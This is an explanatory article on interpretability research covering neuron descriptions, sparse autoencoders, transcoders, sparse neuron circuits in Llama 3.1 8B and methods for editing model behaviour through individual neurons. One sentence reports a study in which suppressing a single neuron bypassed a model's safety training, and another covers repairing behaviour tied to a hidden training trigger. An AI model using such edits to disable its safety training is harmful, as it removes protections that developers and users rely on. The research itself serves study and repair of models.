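When a neuron fires rarely, a description of what it detects has fewer inputs to explain. If it fires on 0.1% of tokens, a million tokens provide about 1,000 examples to examine. Those examples may still have nothing in common, as the early-layer neurons studied by Gurnee and colleagues illustrate. The superposition hypothesis also predicts that rare features will share neurons.

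When a neuron fires rarely, some tests also make a description of it look more accurate than it is. For a neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens, the useless description "never fires" is correct 99.9% of the time. Testing equal numbers of active and silent tokens avoids this problem but understates the effect of false positives. A description that correctly identifies 90% of active tokens and wrongly predicts firing on 1% of silent ones scores 94.5% on a balanced test, but on the full set of tokens only about 8% of its predictions of firing are correct.

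In ordinary text, about 1,000 of every million tokens activate the neuron and 999,000 don't. The description matches 900 of the tokens that activate it but also 9,990 of those that don't, so only about 8% of the tokens it matches activate the neuron. A reliable test of a description for a rarely firing neuron has to include many examples where the neuron doesn't fire, especially ones that closely resemble the inputs it supposedly detects.

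## Explaining a prediction with a few features or neurons

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with gated MLPs, has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and nearly all of them have a nonzero activation on every token. Even with an accurate description of each neuron, nobody could go through them all to find out why the model predicted "are" instead of "is". A usable explanation has to be limited to a few units that account for the prediction. Some researchers look for these units among the model's own neurons. Others train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that reconstructs the model's activations from a few active units in a large dictionary.

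### Threshold detectors trained for interpretation

An SAE reads one vector x from the model, such as the output of an MLP block, and computes the activations of its own units:

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b).

Each row of W is one unit's read vector, b contains the units' biases, and c is a learned constant vector. The SAE then rebuilds x as

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the write vector of unit i. There are usually many more units than entries in x, for example 131,072 units for a vector with a few thousand entries.

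Each SAE unit is a ReLU neuron that fires when its weighted sum of the entries of x − c exceeds −bᵢ. In a language model's own neurons, most of the threshold usually comes from the average input. If c is close to that average, subtracting c removes this contribution, so the SAE's stored biases give its thresholds directly.

What sets these neurons apart is their training. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard loss for one vector as

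‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty with weight λ, which keeps most units at zero. Every write vector must have length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could halve all its activations and double all its write vectors, which would halve the penalty without making the code any sparser.

This loss does not reward units that people can understand. The case for SAEs depends on superposition. If only a few of the stored features are present at once, describing each vector with a few units from a large dictionary might recover them. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) supports this with compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. The theory guarantees recovery only under certain conditions, and Rajamanoharan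 and colleagues acknowledge that SAE research assumes that features are sparse and combine linearly. If a model's features don't fit these assumptions, an SAE will still produce a sparse description, but it may be misleading.

### A threshold that shrinks true activations

Interference makes it hard to choose a unit's threshold. In an example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a unit's weighted sum averages 2 when its feature is present, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the feature is absent, other features still contribute, and the sum averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

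With a bias of zero, the unit fires on half of the inputs that lack the feature. With a bias of −1, it fires on 16% of them and misses only about 2% of the inputs that have the feature. But a ReLU outputs the distance above its threshold, so the average output when the feature is present falls from 2 to about 1.

| Weighted sum | ReLU, bias 0 | ReLU, bias −1 | ReLU, bias −1, output doubled | JumpReLU, threshold 1 |
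|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (feature absent) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 (feature present) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 (feature present) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 (feature present) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Doubling the output corrects the average but exaggerates the differences, because sums from 1.5 to 2.5 now give outputs from 1 to 3. The function in the last column avoids this problem by outputting the whole sum once it passes the threshold.

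The example assumes the feature is present half the time. If it were present on 1% of inputs, about 94% of the unit's activations would be false even with the bias of −1. Detecting rare features therefore requires a higher threshold or much less interference, and raising a ReLU's threshold increases shrinkage.

The L1 penalty also shrinks activations, even without interference. Suppose that x − c is a single feature of strength 1 and λ = 1. The SAE then minimises (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 0.5, so the activation is half the true strength. In general, a feature of strength a gets an activation of a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative.

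Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured this effect in Pythia-2.8B. A standard SAE with 24 active units per token produced reconstructions of one attention block's output that were about 20% too small. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) also measured shrinkage, in SAEs for models that play chess and Othello.

### Whether a unit fires and how strongly

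Rajamanoharan and colleagues' solution, the gated SAE, uses a gate to determine whether each unit fires and a separate calculation, with its own bias and scale, to determine how strongly. The L1 penalty affects only the gate. On the same Pythia vectors, a gated SAE with 27 active units per token produced reconstructions that were only about 1% too small.

Correcting the size of the activations accounts for little of the gated SAE's improvement over a standard SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a standard SAE for a small model, froze its directions, and learned new scales and biases. This removed the shrinkage, but the reconstructions were still much worse than those of a gated SAE. The L1 penalty had evidently also led the standard SAE to learn worse directions.

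If the gate and the strength use the same read direction, the gated unit is equivalent to a JumpReLU unit:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Each unit learns its own threshold θ. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) trains such units with an L0 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each unit that fires, however strongly. For a single feature of strength a, leaving it out adds a² to the loss as reconstruction error and including it adds λ, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 keeps its full value and one of strength 0.8 is set to zero, whereas the L1 penalty would reduce them to 2.5 and 0.3.

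The jump makes θ difficult to train. A small change in θ affects the loss for an input only if the unit's pre-activation lies between the old and new thresholds, so the gradient for a single input is almost always zero. The average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, so training estimates the gradient of that average from the inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ.

A top-k encoder keeps only the k largest activations for each token and has no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, train this kind of encoder only for accurate reconstruction, which removes the pressure to shrink activations. *Llama Scope* (2024) used top-k encoders to train a collection of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B.

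However, top-k gives every token the same number of features, whether the text is simple or complicated. With JumpReLU, the number can vary between tokens, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) combines the two approaches. With k = 32 and a batch of 1,000 tokens, its method keeps the 32,000 largest activations across the batch, so one token might get 10 features and another 80. After training, the method switches to a fixed threshold so that a token's features no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

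In tests on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as top-k SAEs with the same number of active units, and more accurately than gated SAEs. But randomly chosen features from all three kinds of SAE were about equally interpretable, both to people and in automated tests.

### What an SAE leaves out or rearranges

Researchers often test an SAE by replacing the model's vector with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. A common score compares this damage with the damage from replacing the vector with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and a vector of zeros scores 0%. The table shows two results from the gated SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Gemma-7B.

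| Vector replaced | Original loss | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token's vector at layer 20 | 2.543 | 2.784 | 19.589 | 98.6% |
| MLP output at layer 13 | 2.543 | 2.553 | 2.588 | 76.4% |

The first SAE has the higher score but increases the loss over 20 times as much as the second. Its score is high because the baseline is deleting a token's whole vector, which raises the loss so much that any reasonable reconstruction scores well.

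Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to judge an SAE by how much computation it would take to train a model with the same loss. When they inserted an SAE with 16 million units into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the usual measure.

The part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct becomes an error term, a vector with no description. If the error term has a large effect on the prediction, a short list of features leaves out part of the cause.

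The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger SAE may replace one unit with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a unit for punctuation might be replaced by separate units for commas, full stops and question marks. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the features said to cause a prediction will differ. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited units and only one active at a time. It could reconstruct every vector perfectly without explaining anything, by giving each vector its own unit.

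Sparsity can also distort a general feature when a more specific one implies it. Suppose a text about a dog has the features "animal" and "dog". The L0 penalty is 2λ if each feature uses its own unit, but only λ if a single "dog" unit has a write vector that includes the "animal" direction. The "animal" unit can then learn to fire for every animal except dogs. Researchers call this absorption. It is hard to notice because every text that activates the "animal" unit is still about an animal.

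### Transcoders

An SAE reconstructs its input vector, so it describes what the model represents at one point but not how an MLP block computed it. A transcoder takes an MLP block's input and learns to predict the block's output, also using only a few active units. These units replace the block's neurons, and each has a read vector at the input and a write vector at the output, so researchers can follow a computation from one layer's units to the next.

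A unit in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of its own MLP block and several later ones. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used these units in 2025 to trace how a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

A transcoder only imitates the MLP, however. It can produce nearly the same output through different intermediate steps, and it has an error term wherever its output differs from the MLP's.

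### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

The model's own neurons have no reconstruction error, but many researchers assumed that any behaviour would involve too many of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong vectors and a weak method for finding the important units. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from Llama Scope with eight times as many units as the vectors have entries.

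The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should score "have" above "has". Each sentence was paired with one that required the other verb form. There were four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs for choosing the important units and 40 for testing them. The measure was the difference between the model's raw scores for the correct and incorrect verbs.

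The chosen units form a circuit. To test it, Arora and colleagues replaced all the other units' activations with their averages. Suppose the difference in scores is 5 in the intact model, 1 when every unit is set to its average, and 4.6 when only the circuit's units keep their original activations. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9, where 1 is ideal. They also set the circuit's units to their averages and left the others unchanged. If the difference falls to 1.2, the circuit's completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. Completeness should be close to 0, because a higher value means that units outside the circuit can also do the task.

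Earlier work often treated the entries of the MLP block's output vector as the "neurons" to compare with SAE features. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations, which in a gated MLP are the products of the gate and the up-projection. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately, whereas the output vector mixes their contributions. If one hidden neuron causes the model to predict "have", its write vector can spread that effect over all 4,096 entries of the output, each of which then appears to be a small cause.

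### Finding the neurons that matter

Even with hidden activations, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the gap by changing how they estimated each neuron's effect. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves an activation in steps from its value on the counterpart sentence to its value on the original, then multiplies the average gradient over those steps by the total change. This took ten backward passes through the model, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

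Their replacement, RelP, needs one backward pass. For each input, it holds constant the attention weights, the normalisation factor σ and the factor by which SiLU multiplies its input. Most of the model is then linear, so its gradients give consistent estimates. The product of the gate and the up-projection is still nonlinear. If the gate is 2 and the up-projection is 3, the neuron's activation is 6, but multiplying each by its gradient assigns 6 to both. RelP halves these amounts so that they add up to 6.

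With RelP, about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. These circuits were about as sparse as the best SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues found similar results in two Gemma 2 models, where SAEs with more units did not produce noticeably smaller circuits.

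They also traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. Changing the "state" group had no effect on the model's top answer, although the descriptions of its neurons fit the expected reasoning equally well.

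These examples show that researchers can find intermediate steps from neurons, without an SAE or transcoder. They are less direct evidence that neurons are as good as transcoder units, because the original study of the Dallas question examined a different model. Arora and colleagues also left out 12 neurons that were active in every dataset and at many positions. Even 257 neurons are too many for a person to interpret easily.

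### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

Arora and colleagues chose a behaviour and then looked for its neurons. Shilov and colleagues instead searched for groups of neurons in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B without choosing a behaviour first. They used ten million prompts, mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

For each prompt, they estimated how much each neuron affected the model's most likely next token, and they selected the five most important neurons in each layer. They then built a graph linking neurons that were selected together on many more prompts than chance would predict. An algorithm divided the graph into groups, called communities, and they kept those with at most 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most important on more than 20% of prompts.

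A community had to pass three tests on new prompts, all in the same set of layers. Each test set neurons to zero and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's original predictions.

| Test | MLP neurons removed | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | the community | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except the community and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | all except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

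The third test excludes trivial successes. If the MLP neurons in a layer have no effect on a prediction, any handful of them would pass the sufficiency test, because keeping only those neurons would preserve the prediction.

The six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an" illustrate the tests. Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", regardless of whether the community had passed the tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. For example, it changed the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only the six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the same layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

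Removing all the neurons in these layers except the four always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, a smaller effect than removing the six alone. Perhaps some of the other neurons favour words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them. Without the community, the model could still complete some common expressions, such as predicting "example" after "to give you an".

### Neurons that can replace one another

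Removing any one member of the "an" community has almost no effect, but removing certain combinations has a larger one. With the other neurons in these layers already removed, the divergence was 0.65 after removing the members in layers 5 and 14, and 2.20 after also removing the member in layer 12.

Small subsets of the six neurons can also produce most of their combined effect. The neurons in layers 5 and 14 alone gave a divergence of 0.07, almost the same as all six. Without the neuron in layer 14, the strongest, those in layers 5 and 12 still gave about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. A group can therefore pass the necessity test even if no single member is necessary.

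An explanation that uses the fewest possible neurons may not be unique. Two researchers could each find a different pair of neurons that preserves the prediction fairly well, and disagree about the cause even though both pairs contribute in the intact model. A search for the smallest sufficient set also leaves out neurons that would take over if others failed, which anyone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know about too.

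### Few neurons firing and few neurons mattering

The circuits in Llama are small even though its neurons are hardly ever exactly zero. In a ReLU network, activation sparsity limits how many neurons can contribute to an output, because a neuron at zero adds nothing. Nearly every neuron in a gated network like Llama adds something, but most of these contributions may have little effect on a given prediction.

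The size of a neuron's activation is a poor measure of its effect on the prediction. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation raises the log-probability of the next token by 0.01. Another has an activation of 0.3, and each unit raises the log-probability by 2. The first neuron contributes about 0.04 and the second about 0.6, so the neuron with the smaller activation contributes 15 times as much. The effect per unit is the gradient, and multiplying it by the activation gives the estimate that Shilov and colleagues used to rank neurons.

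They compared this ranking with simpler ones, using one million prompts to build the communities. The table shows the share of test prompts on which at least one community passed all three tests.

| How neurons were ranked | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Size of the activation | 2.7% |
| Activation times length of the write vector | 2.7% |
| Gradient | 6.3% |
| Activation times gradient | 9.9% |
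| Activation times gradient, with members then shuffled between communities | 2.9% |

Groups based on activation size did no better than shuffled groups. Using the length of the write vector did not help either, because a long write vector can point in a direction irrelevant to the prediction. At least in this model, then, it is almost impossible to tell which neurons determine the next token from how strongly they respond to the prompt.

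A silent neuron can also matter, depending on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a ReLU neuron promotes "are", has an average activation of 0.5, and outputs zero after "The parent". Setting it to zero changes nothing, but setting it to its average pushes the model towards "are", so its silence helps the model choose "is". Arora and colleagues used averages in their main tests, while Shilov and colleagues used zeros, so their circuits include neurons by slightly different criteria.

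The size of a circuit also depends on what it is meant to explain. Arora and colleagues measured the difference between the scores of two verb forms, so a neuron that raises both scores equally has no effect on their measurement. About 200 neurons can therefore account for the choice between "has" and "have" without accounting for why the model predicts a verb. Critical sparsity is a much broader measure, because it depends on accuracy across sets of tasks.

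### Neurons or learned features

The results on subject-verb agreement remove one argument for SAEs, that explanations in terms of neurons must be much larger. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, and researchers can study them at any stage of the model's training. With SAEs, researchers must train a separate one for each vector they want to describe, and the features depend on the SAE's dictionary size and sparsity penalty.

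But agreement may be an unusually favourable task for neurons. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify a large sample of their communities by function.

| Function | Share of communities | Share of prompts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing particular words | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |

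The few grammatical communities explain many prompts, while those for retrieving facts and performing calculations explain few. Shilov and colleagues suggest that models may have small groups of neurons dedicated to frequent tasks that need precise answers, such as agreement or closing brackets. They have not tested this, and their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily. The labels may also be inaccurate. If they are right, neurons could match SAE features on agreement and still do worse on rarer, more abstract behaviour, which people examining a model for safety often want to understand.

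Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the advantage when a feature is spread over many neurons that each also serve other features. A single SAE unit could represent the feature, whereas a list of the neurons would be long and hard to interpret. As with any neuron, interventions are needed to test whether the unit is something the model uses or a product of the sparsity penalty.

### The prompts without an explanation

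Using all ten million prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a community that passed the tests for 10.3% of held-out prompts. These explanations are partial, because they only need to account for the MLP neurons in one layer. A single community covered at least four layers for 8.7% of prompts and at least twelve for 3.3%. Shuffled groups explained about 3% of prompts in the smaller experiment, so some successes probably do not depend on finding the right group.

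That leaves about 90% of prompts unexplained, but this does not mean that 90% of the model's computation is spread over large numbers of neurons. The method could miss a small group for several reasons:

- It looks only at the last token of a prompt, so it misses neurons that do their work at earlier positions.
- Each division of the graph puts a neuron in only one community, even if the neuron takes part in several computations. Combining six divisions only partly solves this.
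- The estimates of importance are approximate. If several neurons can replace one another, a small change to any one of them may have little effect, which could hide the whole group.
- If removing the MLP neurons in a community's layers barely changes a prediction, the prompt fails the layer necessity test. The prediction may then depend on attention or on other layers.

More data alone might not help much, since the experiment with a tenth of the prompts already explained 9.9%, although it used different test prompts. Changing the method could help more, and Shilov and colleagues do not treat their result as an upper limit.

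Many of these predictions may also depend on a few features that do not correspond to individual neurons. Shilov and colleagues did not run their tests on SAE or transcoder features, so we cannot tell from their results. A direct comparison would apply the same three tests to transcoder units on the prompts where no community passed. If a few units were necessary and sufficient there, with a small error term, the computation would be sparse in transcoder units but not in neurons. If the transcoder units also failed, the computation might involve many features, or both methods might have missed the relevant units.

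## Editing behaviour by silencing, adjusting or adding neurons

### The argument for small edits

Developers might be able to correct an unwanted behaviour by changing the neurons that cause it instead of retraining the whole model. If the behaviour depends on few neurons, and those neurons fire mainly on inputs where it occurs, changing them should change the behaviour without affecting the model's responses to other inputs.

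Removing a neuron from a ReLU layer subtracts ho from the block's output, where h is the neuron's activation and o is its write vector. On tokens where the neuron is silent, h is zero, so the output does not change.

Redundant neurons break the first premise. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, changes almost nothing.

Polysemantic neurons violate the second premise. Suppose an unwanted behaviour occurs on 1,000 of every million tokens, and a neuron fires on 900 of these and on 4,000 others. Removing the neuron changes the block's output on 4,900 tokens, 82% of which are unrelated to the behaviour, and has no effect on the remaining 100 tokens where the behaviour occurs. In a gated model, the second premise is never exactly true, because nearly every neuron adds something to the output on every token.

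A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so even a precise edit can change the rest of the answer if it changes a single token.

### Five kinds of edit

The table shows how each edit changes what a ReLU neuron adds to the block's output. Here z is the neuron's pre-activation and h = max(0, z).

| Edit | Contribution after the edit | Tokens affected |
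|---|---|---|
| Ablate the neuron | 0 | those on which it fires |
| Shift its output by Δ | (h + Δ)o | all |
| Raise its threshold by c | max(0, z − c)o | those on which it fires |
| Replace its write vector | ho′ | those on which it fires |
| Add a detector | ho + max(0, r′·x + b′)o′ | those on which the new neuron fires |

Researchers often make such changes only while the model runs, but each can also be made permanent by editing the model's parameters. Setting a neuron's write vector o to zero ablates the neuron permanently. Adding the fixed vector Δo to the block's output bias has the same effect as shifting the neuron's output by Δ on every token. This shift uses only the neuron's write vector and does not depend on when the neuron fires.

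Setting a neuron to zero shifts the block's average output, unlike setting it to its average activation. If the activation averages 0.8, zeroing it subtracts 0.8o from the block's average output, where o is the neuron's output vector. The shift matters most for neurons that are active on nearly every token, because later layers may rely on their average contribution as a constant.

### Raising a threshold

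Raising a ReLU neuron's threshold silences its weak activations but also shrinks the rest, as it does in an SAE. The table shows the effect of raising a threshold by 1.

| Output before | Output after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 9 | 10% |

This edit suits a neuron whose strong activations are useful and whose weak ones are false alarms. Lengthening the write vector by a factor of 10/9 would restore the strongest activation's full effect. The edit helps little if the unwanted behaviour comes from strong activations. To silence an activation of 10, the threshold would have to rise by 10, which would silence all the weaker ones too.

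A gated neuron usually has no bias to change, so an editor can instead change the gate's read vector along a direction in which every token has nearly the same value. If this lowers the gate's pre-activation from 4 to 3, its SiLU output falls from 3.93 to 2.86 and the gate stays open. If it lowers the pre-activation from 0.5 to −0.5, the output goes from 0.31 to −0.19. The weak activation changes sign instead of disappearing, and the neuron pushes in the opposite direction.

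### Early methods for editing facts

Much of the early work on editing tried to change facts stored in a model. In 2022, Dai and colleagues identified "knowledge neurons" associated with particular facts in the language model BERT. *Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing these neurons' activations changed the facts the model expressed. It also cites a 2026 study in which suppressing a single neuron bypassed a model's safety training.

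Rank-one editing changes the write vectors of many neurons together. It treats a weight matrix W as a memory that turns a "key" k into a "value" Wk. In an MLP block, the key can be the activation vector and the value the block's output. To give a new key k* a different value, the edit replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

The vector Λ sets the change in the value, and C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys k that the matrix already handles. The inverse of C shifts the edit away from directions that are prominent in those keys.

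For example, suppose an existing key is (1, 0) and the new key is (0.6, 0.8). Without C, changing the new key's value by a vector v would also change the old key's value by 0.6v. If the first direction is common in existing keys, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, using C reduces the change in the old key's value to about 0.009v.

This protection depends on C describing the relevant keys. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, prove that if the new key has a component outside the span of the recorded keys, C cannot account for that component, and the edit may disturb existing associations. Their method avoids this by repairing behaviour learned in training, such as mislabelling images that contain a hidden trigger. The training data contained the trigger, so its key is among the recorded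 ones. They also found that the best layer to edit varied between cases, although earlier work on image classifiers usually edited the last layer.

Transformer-Patcher (2023) added neurons instead of rewriting existing weights. For each mistake, it trained a new neuron in the model's last MLP block to correct it and to stay inactive on other inputs. When Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied rank-one edits and a related method many times in succession, the models gradually forgot earlier edits and lost general ability, and then their performance collapsed.

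### A dial for investment bias

Park and colleagues changed a general tendency instead of a fact. They gave language models equal amounts of good and bad evidence about each of 427 companies and asked whether to buy or sell the stock. The bias score is

π = (number of "buy" − number of "sell") ÷ (number of "buy" + number of "sell"),

so 1 means always buy, −1 always sell, and 0 an equal number of each.

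Park and colleagues first used gradients to find neurons whose activations most affected the model's preference for "buy" over "sell". For each candidate, they measured how π changed as they added a constant Δ to its activation on every token. They used half of the companies to find the Δ needed to reach each of several target scores, then tested those values on the other half. They chose the neuron that came closest to the targets as the dial.

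In all five models they tested, π rose or fell steadily as Δ increased. The table shows the three models that needed a correction to reach a neutral score.

| Model | π before | π after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | −0.010 | 29.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.623 | −0.026 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.095 | +0.010 | 21.1% |

Each decision that switches from "buy" to "sell" counts twice in the score, so the changes in π correspond to net switches of about 29%, 32% and 4%. In the first two models, nearly all of the changed decisions must have switched from "buy" to "sell". In DeepSeek-R1-14B, most of the changes cancelled out, so π changed little even though many individual decisions changed. This model reasons at length before it answers, and even with strong settings its reasoning could end in either decision.

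The dial had little effect on other tasks. With the dial set to scores of −0.3, 0 and 0.3, results on seven sets of general and financial questions changed by at most 1.6 percentage points, and no decline was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When Park and colleagues lengthened the prompt from about 550 to 16,000 tokens, an instruction to be pessimistic weakened, but a dial setting of initially equal strength did not.

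However, the right setting depends on the task. Qwen3-8B needed a Δ of −11.44 to be neutral in the original test but −34.42 when it had to search earnings calls for its own evidence. With the second setting, the model also made 88% more of its searches about possible losses than it did without the dial.

In an ordinary MLP block, such a shift only adds a fixed multiple of the neuron's write vector. The results show that this vector can control the model's preference for buying, but showing that the neuron's normal activity causes the bias would require ablating the neuron.

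### A small edit that acts as a bias

In *A Bias in Disguise* (November 2026), Syed found that training can produce the same kind of edit even when no one intends it. Syed studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to repeat itself when it reasons before answering. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model finished its reasoning on only one or two of 500 mathematics problems, and its accuracy was 15.4%.

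Syed trained only a small set of weights, those with the largest gradients, on the model's own correct answers.

| Weights trained | Accuracy, largest gradients | Accuracy, random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0% | not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

Choosing the right weights was essential when editing 1,398 weights but made little difference in the largest edit, which changed 139,750. A successful edit of that size is therefore weak evidence that the particular weights it changed are responsible for the behaviour.

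Of the 1,398 weights, 888 belonged to four units in the first three layers. These units are in attention blocks, not MLP blocks, but each also has an activation and a write vector. Their activations hardly vary; one unit's activation averages −2.688 with a standard deviation of 0.067. Changing that unit's write vector by δ adds a nearly constant −2.688δ to every token's vector. The model has no bias terms, so this is an easy way to add the equivalent of one.

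Syed tested this explanation by training only the write vectors of these four units, which gave about the same accuracy as the edit of 1,398 weights. Training four random units from the same matrices raised accuracy to only about 20%. Syed then left the model's weights unchanged and added one fixed vector in each of the three layers. Accuracy on 96 problems was 45.8%, compared with 42.7% for the trained edit and 11.5% for the original model. But the model finished only 57 answers with the fixed vectors, compared with 69 with the trained edit, so the small variations in the units' activations may also contribute.

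The explanation covers only part of the 1,398-weight edit. Editing only the 888 weights in the four units gave about 25% accuracy, and editing only the other 510 gave about 33%. The model finished only about 60 to 65 answers with either part alone, but about 340 with both. This suggests that the edit must exceed some threshold before the model stops looping. Syed did not test whether the other 510 weights also act as a constant.

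The edit mostly removed an obstacle, since the original model solved 41.0% of the problems without a reasoning step, about the same as the edited model did with one. An edit of 139,750 weights also raised accuracy on simpler mathematics problems from 13.6% to 56.1%. Accuracy on programming problems fell from 27.4% to 23.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How to add a detector

A constant change affects every input, but an added neuron can limit the change to places where the model is about to make a particular mistake. Such a neuron requires a read vector, a threshold and a write vector. In *Kolpona*, Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026) give formulas for all three and use them to correct mistakes in code that describes digital circuits.

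They first collect token vectors from places where the mistake starts and from ordinary places, then average each group. Subtracting the ordinary average from the mistake average gives the direction d. For a new token vector x, the dot product d·x measures how much x resembles the vectors from places where the mistake starts. The detector should fire when d·x exceeds a threshold τ.

A higher τ gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Suppose d·x, in suitable units, averages 0 on ordinary tokens and 4 on target tokens, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If 1,000 of every million tokens are targets, the detector performs as follows.

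| Threshold τ | Targets detected | Targets missed | False alarms | Correct firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 977 | 23 | 22,700 | 4% |
| 3 | 841 | 159 | 1,350 | 38% |
| 4 | 500 | 500 | 32 | 94% |

With the threshold at 2, midway between the averages, nearly all of the detector's firings are false alarms because targets are rare. A threshold of 4 avoids this but misses half of the targets. A read vector that separates the two groups better could reduce both kinds of error. If the averages were 6 standard deviations apart, a threshold of 4 would miss only 2% of the targets, with the same number of false alarms.

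Farazi and colleagues set τ above the values of d·x on nearly all ordinary tokens, accepting misses to avoid false alarms. One of their neurons fired at 47 of the 96 places where it should have fired and at none of the ordinary places they checked, a result similar to the last row of the table.

### Thresholds and outputs in a gated model

The models that Farazi and colleagues edited use gated MLPs without biases. A neuron with gate vector g, up-projection vector p and write vector u adds

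u · SiLU(g·x) · (p·x).

They set g = γ(d − τb), where b is a direction along which every token has a value of about 1. The gate's pre-activation is then about γ(d·x − τ), which is positive when d·x exceeds τ. The number γ controls how sharply the gate opens.

The sharpness matters because SiLU gives small negative outputs below its threshold. In the example with τ = 3 and γ = 1, a target with d·x = 4 gives a gate output of 0.73. An average ordinary token gives −0.14, so ordinary tokens would receive about a fifth of the intended change, in the opposite direction. With γ = 5, the two outputs are 4.97 and about −0.000005. Farazi and colleagues discarded an early edit because its gate opened too gradually and affected every token.

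The up-projection can make a neuron's effect depend on a second piece of information. For example, circuit descriptions specify whether a reset should happen immediately or wait for the next clock signal, and the model often wrote the wrong kind. One added neuron's gate opens where the code has to specify the kind of reset. The sign of its up-projection, p·x, depends on the description's wording and determines which of two next tokens the neuron promotes. On 128 practice tasks, adding this neuron reduced the number of immediate resets where the description called for clocked ones from 52 to 21.

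The write vector u should raise the score of the desired token without changing the scores of certain other tokens. Farazi and colleagues use the shortest vector that meets these conditions. Suppose the target token's score changes by u₁ + 0.5u₂ and a protected token's score by u₂. The shortest vector that raises the target's score by 4 is (3.2, 1.6), but it also raises the protected token's score by 1.6. The vector (4, 0) is slightly longer and leaves the protected token's score unchanged.

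### Results for hardware code

Farazi and colleagues edited Qwen3.5-4B by replacing 25 neurons that had low average activity on practice tasks. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, proposed the edits under their supervision. In this approach, called weight-space programming, a capable language model rewrites another network's weights without gradient training. Sixteen of the neurons were for the model working alone, and nine were for a version that uses tools.

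| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval (circuit code) | 31.7% | 55.4% |
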